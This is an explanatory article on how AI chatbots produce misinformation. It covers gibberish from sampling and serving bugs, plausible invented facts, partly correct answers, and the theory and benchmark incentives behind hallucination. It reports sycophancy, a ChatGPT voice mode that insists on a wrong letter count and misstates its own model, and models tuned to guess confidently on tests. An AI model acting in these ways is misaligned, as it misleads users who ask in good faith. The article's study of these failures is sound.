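# Misinformation from AI systems: gibberish, plausible falsehoods and partly correct answers

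## What misinformation from an AI system is

Misinformation from an AI system is false or misleading content that a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude gives to a person who asked in good faith. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers, and the customer took the airline to a tribunal. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) cites both cases, along with a survey in which 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Both answers were readable but wrong, which is the usual pattern, and the way these programs produce text helps explain why.

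### How a language model produces an answer

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Given "In Wales, NHS prescriptions are", a good model returns a high probability for "free" and a tiny one for "purple". The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes a few hundred rounds.

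The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over huge amounts of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in this text "true" or "false", so the model receives only examples of fluent language. The probable continuation is still usually correct on a well-documented subject, because most of what people write about it is correct. But the patterns in the text do not determine the answer to an obscure question, such as a stranger's birthday, and a fluent guess looks exactly like a fact.

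A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers, have people or other programs grade its answers, and adjust it to make the kinds of answer that earn high grades more likely. A chatbot's helpful, assured tone comes largely from this stage. So does abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". An abstention may annoy the person asking, but it contains no claim about the subject, so it cannot misinform them about it.

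Many chatbots also use retrieval. The software turns the question into a web search, fetches some pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model predicts an answer from all of that text. Retrieval can supply facts that are newer than the training text, but the model still predicts its answer in the same way, so it can garble accurate pages or repeat false claims from unreliable ones. The microscopic bees in Google's summary, for example, came from a page of satire.

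### Misinformation, disinformation and intent

People who study false information usually classify it by motive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, does so in its profile of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. That profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines misinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, and disinformation as such content from an actor who explicitly intends to deceive or cause harm. Shao instead defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether through ignorance, error or deceit, and disinformation as the deliberate part of it.

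When a chatbot states a falsehood, it is unclear whose intent should count. If a pharmacist quotes a customer the wrong price, by contrast, one can find out what the pharmacist believed and whether the shop stood to gain. In the bees example, the writer of the original page was joking, Google did not want to mislead anyone, and the model computed probable words, so the reader got a falsehood although nobody meant to deceive. If the page had been a deliberate fraud, somebody would have intended to deceive, but the software would have gone through the same steps and the reader would have seen the same sort of sentence. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025), an earlier version of the essay, quotes the communication scholar Schäfer, who says that "traditional distinctions between misinformation and disinformation blur" when a machine produces a falsehood without clear intent.

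Intent still matters for some purposes. A court will want to know whether a company knew its chatbot was giving out wrong fares, and a person who has a model write propaganda is spreading disinformation. But for someone who asked an honest question, a definition based on effect is more useful. Content is misinformation if it contradicts the best available evidence or leaves a reasonable reader believing something false, whatever anyone intended. The clause about evidence is Shao's. The clause about the reader covers answers that mislead even though every statement in them is true and none contradicts the evidence. This definition also works without settling whether a model can intend anything.

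Shao argues that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation. Researchers trace human falsehoods to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, but a system that predicts words makes errors in a different way. Shao arranges inaccuracies in a ring according to how much control people have over them. Control is greatest when someone asks for a fake or writes a flawed prompt. It is less direct when developers add well-meant constraints that distort the output, as when an image generator misrepresents the make-up of a population. It is smallest for hallucinations, where a person starts the process but does not choose the particular falsehood.

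The essay is inconsistent about whether hallucination is a kind of misinformation. Its introduction says it is, but its conclusion calls hallucination "technically and conceptually different from misinformation". Under Shao's own broad definition, only the introduction can be right, because a false answer contradicts the evidence whatever its cause. The argument does support the claim that hallucination has different causes and may need different remedies. Many existing remedies assume a communicator with beliefs and motives, and there is no obvious reason why they should work on a system whose errors come from word prediction.

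### What people mean by "hallucination"

"Hallucination" is the everyday name for a model's false output, but the word has several meanings that only partly overlap. A blog post from Scott Logic, a software consultancy, separates three. Researchers in language processing, who have used the word since about 2017, mostly mean unfaithfulness, where the output contains information that the input does not support, such as a meeting summary that includes events missing from the transcript. Outside universities, the word more often means falsehood. Some writers also apply it to nonsense. OpenAI uses a narrow version of the everyday sense and defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work.

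In ordinary cases, an output can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not another. A summary that adds a date missing from the original document is unfaithful to it, even if the date is correct. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately conveys a mistaken document. Google's summary about bees was an example of this, or close to one, because the satirical page did contain the claim. A researcher checking the summary against its source could have passed it, but it is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition, and Shao counts it as one. Readers therefore need to know what the testers counted before they can learn much from a published hallucination rate.

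Technical usage of "hallucination" can be broader still. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about software that detects hallucinations, divides them into eleven types. Several are what most people would expect, such as a wrong fact, a made-up person or a quotation that nobody can trace. Others include leaving out details from a source document, repetitive or disjointed writing, and ignoring a requested length or tone. Some of these fit poorly with the paper's own definition, under which a hallucination "appears credible". Disjointed text does not appear credible, and an answer that runs to 300 words when 200 were requested does not misinform the reader by being too long.

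In the same paper, Xu and colleagues tested their detector on each type of error in their taxonomy, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many errors it catches with how many of its alarms are correct. On the two types in which a statement contradicts established knowledge, it scored only 36 and 27, mostly because it classified the errors as sound text. They put this down to a lack of background knowledge, particularly in smaller models like theirs. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to human readers too, since they cannot see that a fluent sentence is false without already knowing something about the subject.

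NIST prefers the word "confabulation". In medicine it describes patients who fill a gap in memory with an invented account, without meaning to deceive. NIST uses it for false content that a system presents confidently, and also for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same context. To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, but a language model answering a question produces an account and does not perceive anything, so "confabulation" fits better in this respect. NIST also notes that some commenters object that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection applies to "confabulation", which also began as a description of people.

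Scott Logic objects to both words because they make false output sound like a malfunction, when the same process of word prediction produces both true and false sentences. Critics who agree have proposed blunter names, including "bullshit" and "careless speech". Scott Logic's account seems right for pretraining, but its post goes too far in concluding that nothing separates true output from false. Post-training can make a model more likely to abstain where it would otherwise guess, and OpenAI's argument that hallucinations are avoidable depends on this. Still, the objection is a useful warning against expecting to find a separate fault behind every wrong answer.

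### How official risk lists divide the ground

Lists of AI risks classify wrong answers in different ways. NIST names twelve risks of generative AI, and three of them cover wrong answers. "Confabulation" covers the production of false content. "Information integrity" covers its circulation, including deliberate campaigns. "Human-AI configuration" covers how readers respond, for instance by deferring too much to an automated system. One bad answer about a medicine could fall under all three if the software produced it, a patient believed it and the patient then posted it online.

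The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has one domain for misinformation and another for deliberate misuse. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, reproduces the wording of the two relevant subdomains. "False or misleading information" covers systems that unintentionally produce or spread wrong or deceptive content and so leave users with mistaken beliefs. The other covers damage to society's shared sense of reality, for example through highly personalised content.

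MIT's wording is useful because it covers the text's effect on the user's beliefs as well as the text itself. But both lists are built for organisations that need to assign responsibility for risks, and their categories are coarse. An answer with one outdated figure, an answer that is entirely wrong and an answer that misleads by omission can all fall into the same category. OpenAI's scheme for scoring tests is also coarse. It sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, which works for a birthday but much less well for a paragraph of advice.

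### Four questions and an example

A finer division comes from putting four questions to an answer:

- Can a reader understand it?
- Is each claim in it true?
- Do its sources support it?
- Does the reader end up with a true belief?

In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman lives in Cardiff, the capital of Wales, and her doctor and pharmacy are both in the city. She asks a chatbot, "I live in Cardiff. Do I have to pay for my prescription?"

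She does not. Wales abolished prescription charges in 2007, Northern Ireland in 2010 and Scotland in 2011, according to Hits Radio's *Calls for 'unfair' prescription costs in England to be scrapped* (October 2026). The NHS in England still charges £9.90 per item, so three medicines on one prescription cost £29.70. Contraception is free, and some groups are exempt, including children under 16 and people aged 60 or over. The charge rose from £9.35 to £9.65 in 2023/24 and to £9.90 in 2024/25, and is frozen through 2026/27, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS prescription charges frozen for second year in a row*.

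The charge depends on where a doctor issues the prescription and where a pharmacy dispenses it, not directly on where she lives, according to the rules published by the NHSBSA, the NHS body that deals with help with health costs. If she took her Welsh prescription to a pharmacy in Bristol, she would pay unless she qualified for help. If her doctor were in England, she would also pay, even at a Welsh pharmacy, unless she held an entitlement card. A prescription issued or dispensed in Northern Ireland is free throughout the UK. Her question doesn't say where the surgery or the pharmacy is, and real questions tend to leave out such details. Shao notes that vague or under-specified prompts make false output more likely.

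*One in ten patients in England go without medicine* (Wilkinson and Pickover, 2026) reports a poll in which a tenth of adults in England had gone without a medicine in the past year because of the charge. The stakes are modest, but a wrong "yes" could lead someone in Cardiff to leave behind a medicine that is free there.

The table sets out the forms a bad answer to her could take. All the outputs are made up.

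| Form | Understandable? | Every claim true? | Sources support it? | Reader's belief | Example of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | No | No claim to check | No claim to check | Unchanged | "Prescription the item item of of £ nations pay pay pay" |
| Invented fact | Yes | No | No | False | "Yes. Wales brought back a reduced charge of £4.20 per item in 2019." |
| Repeated falsehood | Yes | No | Yes, but the source is wrong | False | "Yes. Everyone in the UK aged 18 to 59 pays for prescriptions unless they receive benefits." |
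| Partly correct answer | Yes | Most are | For the most part | True on the main point, false on a detail | "No. Prescriptions are free in Wales. In England they cost £9.65 per item." |
| Misleading true answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | False | "Millions of people in the UK pay £9.90 per item. Under-16s and people aged 60 or over pay nothing." |

The third question separates an invented fact from a repeated falsehood, and the text of the answer alone does not show which one it is. The £4.20 charge counts as invented because it has no source. If the model had taken that figure from a website, the same sentence would be a repeated falsehood. If the system used retrieval, someone can open the page and check. When the answer comes from training alone, outsiders seldom have access to the training text, so they may never find out whether the falsehood was invented or repeated.

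A partly correct answer can have faults other than an old price. "Prescriptions are free for anyone who lives in Wales" is too general, and would mislead the woman at the counter in Bristol. An answer can also correctly say "no" but link to a page about dental charges, which does not support it. She would believe the right thing in that case, but she could not verify it, and a reader who trusts that link may trust the next one too.

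Whether an answer misleads also depends on who asked. The last output in the table tells a 45-year-old in Leeds, with no exemption, more or less what she needs to know. It gives the woman in Cardiff the impression that she has to pay, because she would reasonably assume that the reply applies to her. The NHS page on charges opens with the £9.90 figure and doesn't mention England. This omission is harmless for a patient in Leeds, but a chatbot that repeats the line to someone in Cardiff can mislead them.

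Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, has no row of its own because it can cause several of the forms. Suppose the woman had written, "I'm sure I have to pay, don't I?" A sycophantic model might give the fictitious £4.20 charge, repeat the claim about everyone aged 18 to 59, or select true sentences about England that seem to confirm her view. A fact-checker would mark the £4.20 charge as false but find nothing to correct in the sentences about England, even though sycophancy had produced both.

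## Gibberish and why it rarely misleads anyone

Gibberish is output that nobody can understand as a claim, such as word salad, endless repetition or stray characters. It can appear when the software picks a very unlikely word, when the text falls into a loop, when a prompt contains a string that was rare in the training data, or when the code that runs the model has a bug. Some of these causes also produce readable but wrong answers, which are much harder to notice.

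### How the software picks unlikely words

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The exponential function, exp, turns a modest gap between scores into a large gap between probabilities, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high temperature narrows the gaps between probabilities, while a low one widens them so much that the top-scoring token is nearly always chosen.

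Suppose one sensible word scores 10 and 50,000 nonsense words score −5 each. At T = 1, the sensible word adds exp(10), about 22,026, to the sum. Each nonsense word adds only 0.0067, but together they add 337, which gives nonsense a 1.5% chance. Any particular nonsense word has a chance of about one in 3.3 million. At T = 2, the sensible word adds only 148 and the nonsense words together add 4,104, so the chance of nonsense rises to about 96.5%.

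If every step had the same 1.5% chance of producing a nonsense word as this one, a 300-word answer would contain four or five on average. The model would also predict later words from text that included them. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) measured how bad text leads to more bad text in long stories that a model continued from its own earlier passages. A second model judged 82% of continuations clean when the preceding passages were all clean, and 28% when they had all degenerated. It also counted a wandering plot as degeneration, so only some of the degenerate text was gibberish.

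Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, described gibberish from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they sampled from the model's full probability distribution, a news story about unicorns in the Andes turned into one about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge". They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

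Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and picks only from that set. In the example at T = 1, the sensible word has a probability of 98.5%, so p = 0.95 leaves only that word and rules out nonsense. A higher p can let nonsense back in. With p = 0.99, about 16,800 nonsense words remain, with a combined chance of 0.5%. At T = 2, top-p hardly helps if the software applies the temperature first, because the sensible word then has only 3.5%. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, works better here. Keeping the top 40 reduces the chance of nonsense to about 2%. But Holtzman and colleagues point out that a fixed number doesn't suit every context, since sometimes hundreds of words could reasonably come next and sometimes only one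 or two.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the software picks has some real chance of coming next. This protects against nonsense but not against falsehoods such as "Wales brought back a reduced charge of £4.20", in which every word could reasonably follow the one before it.

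### How text falls into loops

Always choosing probable text causes a different kind of gibberish. When Holtzman and colleagues had software search for a highly probable continuation of the unicorn story, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that nearly any phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. Training text also contributes. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and in the output.

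Better training data and larger models made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a version about twenty times larger looped in 37%.

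One proposed explanation for looping is that a small model may fail to learn which step comes next. Suppose the training examples take a useful step 70% of the time and return to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it spreads the 70% across all five, at 14% each. Going back is then the most probable option, and at low temperature the software picks it repeatedly. A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the model still hasn't learned which step is useful, so its working remains longer than necessary.

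Loops are rarer in commercial models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of the tasks, against 62% for the worst open model, and Claude did not loop on two ordinary benchmarks. Unusual prompts also raise the rate. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs from models given almost no prompt, but most people don't use chatbots that way.

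### Tokens the model barely knows

Some entries in a model's vocabulary rarely appear in its training text, so training barely adjusts the numbers that represent them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls these "under-trained tokens". They are one source of glitch tokens, which make a model's output fail to match its input. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models.

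Newer models still have this problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, failed at least one test on about 12% of its tokens. That figure overstates the risk of gibberish, because a model could fail on a token just by miscounting its characters.

The paper's main example is a plausible falsehood rather than gibberish. The model correctly described a library of icons when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but it described a game about building forts when the prompt contained "fortawesome", without the space. Someone who had never heard of the icon library would have no reason to doubt the second answer.

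### Faults in the software that runs the model

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers. Developers saw nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) also describes unintelligible mixtures of Spanish and English.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an optimisation that introduced a bug. A model handles tokens as numbers, and the bug made it choose slightly wrong numbers. The low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic were giving incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics chips. OpenAI investigated after receiving reports of odd responses. Seven minutes after its first public notice, it posted that it had identified the issue, and about seven and a half hours after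 the notice, it posted that ChatGPT was operating normally.

In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains three overlapping faults that were hard to find. Only one caused obvious corruption. From August 25 a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Discarding the least likely tokens doesn't protect against this fault, because the fault makes the bad token likely. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

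Another fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. In the example above, this would leave only nonsense to choose from. In ordinary text, the second most probable token is often a reasonable one, so the same fault can make an answer only a little worse.

The remaining fault began on August 5, when the system started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users had complained of poorer answers since early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. Growing complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, and it fixed the fault on September 4. The routing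 fault lasted about a month, compared with eight days at most for the visible corruption. It was less visible, but it also affected few requests at first, which may have contributed to the delay.

Similar breakdowns still happen. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about 11 hours in August 2026 when an OpenAI model intermittently returned malformed or incomplete responses. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time. Two of them stored recent calculations and discarded the oldest entries as the conversation went on, and both eventually produced gibberish in every test run. When the researchers made the software keep the first entry, which they believe had always been present in training, neither model produced gibberish in any run.

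### Why gibberish seldom misinforms

In August 2026 a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate a PDF. The reply began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). The user lost some time but could hardly have been misled, because the reply made no claim that anyone could believe. The failure was also obvious, so the user could try again, go elsewhere or complain.

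The explanation that followed was easier to believe. The American Bazaar cites a company statement that the word salad was a "rare temporary generation glitch" and that starting a fresh chat usually cleared it. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) attributes the "glitch" description to the official Grok account and warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. If the chatbot wrote the statement, it may have had no information about the cause. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The statement may still have been right, but readers could not judge it from its wording the way they could judge the word salad.

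*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also separates gibberish from error. It instructs its grading model to flag garbled characters, loops and word salad, but not a coherent answer that is incorrect. The grading model must also flag a meaningful answer surrounded by incoherent fragments. This mixed case is an exception to the argument that gibberish rarely misleads, because a reader may skip the fragments and believe the rest even if it is false, although the fragments give some warning.

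Gibberish alerts people to a problem only if they see it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens inside a model's reasoning, after which the text continued almost normally. Some responses containing these bursts were otherwise successful, so training rewarded them, which probably made the bursts more common.

### Grammatical text that does not hold together

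Some text is grammatical and sounds confident but makes no sense as a whole. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) prints a sample in which researchers in Berlin unearth evidence, dating from more than "50 decades", of artists who "ate meals on seven different occasions". Unlike word salad, the sample makes claims, but they are so odd that most readers would soon stop believing them.

Faulty reasoning can be much harder to spot than gibberish. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly noted that such numbers must be divisible by 2 and by 11, but it made a mistake with the 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Duan and colleagues found that models often repeat their reasoning before they repeat any sentence. Each sentence is still new and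 grammatical, so a reader has to follow the argument to notice that it isn't progressing.

Many readers only want the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot told the woman in Cardiff, "The £9.90 charge applies to each item. Wales does not count items, so you pay £9.90 once for the whole prescription." The second sentence is nonsense as an explanation, but it makes a clear, false claim about what she owes. This answer is misinformation, and she may well believe it unless she stops to check the logic.

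Some false answers are easy to check. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". The software spelled the word out correctly but still gave the answer as three, even after Husk objected several times. Anyone could find this error by counting the letters. The voice mode also gave its underlying model as GPT-6, which was false, but nothing in the conversation showed this. An OpenAI employee corrected the claim, saying that the voice mode ran on an older model.

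## How models invent plausible facts

The voice mode that miscounted the e's in "seventeen" failed at a task that follows a rule software can learn. OpenAI's 2025 paper reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

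### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how often a model would invent facts even if every sentence in its training text were true. They looked at arbitrary facts, which nobody can deduce from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 reports of lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in it. Alan Turing's method estimates the chance that the next report will describe a lunch missing from the training text as 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The method uses lunches that appear once to estimate the chance of seeing a missing one because many of them could easily have been missing too.

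The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models. A model is calibrated if, when claims are grouped by the probability it gives them, each group makes up about the same share of its output as of natural text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards probabilities that match the text.

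About 20% of the lunch reports in natural text are new, so a calibrated model has to devote about 20% of its own lunch reports to lunches that were not in its training text. For every real lunch of this kind there are countless false ones that sound just as likely, and the model has no means of telling them apart. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false. In symbols, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

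MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once, which is 20% here. The miscalibration term is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The next term is tiny when false claims far outnumber true ones, as they do with lunches, and the last term shrinks as the number of training documents, n, grows. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets if unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one version of the bound guarantees nothing once the training text is very large compared with the number of plausible claims missing from it. A further assumption about how evenly the remaining probability is spread across the unseen facts removes this problem.

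On this account, the woman in Cardiff is fairly likely to get a correct answer to her original question, because many pages mention that prescriptions are free in Wales. The model would be more likely to invent an answer if she asked when her local pharmacy closes on Boxing Day, because that fact might appear on one page or none, and "4 pm" is a plausible reply.

### From writing an answer to judging one

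The 2023 result left out the user's question and the option of replying "I don't know", both of which matter to someone using a chatbot. OpenAI's paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, includes both. It compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to reject false ones, so a model that is bad at judging statements must also write false ones.

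The judging test is half true and half false. The true half comes from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the false half is a random selection of plausible errors. To turn a model into a judge, the researchers use its probabilities. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, they count this as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". They then prove that:

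err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output lies above the 1/|E| threshold with how much of the training text does.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. The first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement above the threshold takes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all false statements, these make up at least a tenth of that output. The second is rejecting a true statement, which happens when it lies below the threshold. If much of the training text lies below the threshold, so does much of the model's output, to within δ. True statements can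 account for only a little of this below-threshold output, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be false. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each kind concerns only half of the test.

A model asked for a stranger's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability is just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, which is right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is 50%. The bound gives an error rate of at least 100% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

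Real training text contains some birthdays many times, some once and some never. For arbitrary facts like these, OpenAI's paper derives a floor that depends on the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is again 364 for a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The correction terms matter only when data are scarce. With perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. The paper also describes a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so no proof could raise the lower bound much.

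This figure is an average over birthdays, weighted by how often each one comes up. Einstein's birthday appears often in training text, and large models seldom get it wrong. Most of the errors are about people whose birthdays the training text doesn't contain, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a far higher error rate.

Pretraining also keeps δ small. If a model's output lay above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities above it down or up would improve the model's predictions, so training should have made that correction by the time it settles. When δ is small, the model can avoid few of the errors.

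Some errors have causes other than missing facts. An older kind of model that predicted each word from the previous two could not tell whether "was completely out of" should lead to "his mind" or "her mind", because the earlier pronoun was too far back. On an even mix of the two, it would be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learned from. Models can also fail on questions that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, or that differ too much from their training text. They also repeat false claims from that text, though these are not inventions.

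### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

OpenAI argues that post-training has failed to teach models to abstain more reliably because developers tune them to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Any chance of being right, however small, therefore makes guessing the better choice.

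The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and to state the value of t in the instructions. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, answering is worthwhile only at more than 75% confidence. The penalty is then 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and the guess that used to earn 0.25 on average now earns −2.

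| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty (t = 0) | 1 point off (t = 0.5) | 3 points off (t = 0.75) | 9 points off (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its marking guide an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up fact. Several of the tests also use a language model to mark answers, and it may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

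Accuracy scores can hide how often a model gives wrong answers, because they don't distinguish errors from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the paper. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Accuracy alone puts the older model ahead by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

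The argument about tests convincingly explains the incentives, but the evidence for it is less direct than the mathematics of pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that tests do not themselves cause hallucinations. Tests affect models through the decisions of developers, who also have other goals. The argument is supported by a proof and a survey of tests, but not by an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. People who grade a model's answers may also favour a confident tone, which would encourage guessing even if every test changed its scoring.

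### Signs inside the model that it is guessing

A scoring rule can encourage abstention only if something in the model differs between a known answer and a guess. Several studies have found such differences. Kalai and Vempala cite work in which researchers identified invented facts using only the model, from its internal numbers, from the probabilities it gave to words, or by asking it further questions. OpenAI's paper cites evidence that a model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, help to predict whether its answer is correct.

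Anyone can check for an invented fact by asking the model the same question again. A model that has learned Einstein's birthday should give the same date every time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's. Disagreement between answers is a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same falsehood every time.

Post-training can make some of these signals less reliable. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions, its stated probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after post-training. The useful property for a chatbot is what OpenAI calls behavioural calibration, which is simpler because the model doesn't have to report a percentage. It only has to answer when its chance of being right is above the requested threshold, and otherwise abstain or say something vaguer, such as "sometime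 in autumn" instead of "September 30".

A model may not need to be very capable to recognize what it doesn't know. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model that knows a little Māori has to work out how far to trust its answer. A very capable model would not stop inventing facts just because it could detect its inventions. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal, superintelligent model would invent them if its only goal were to predict text.

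### Scores on tests that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. This is equivalent to adding one point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

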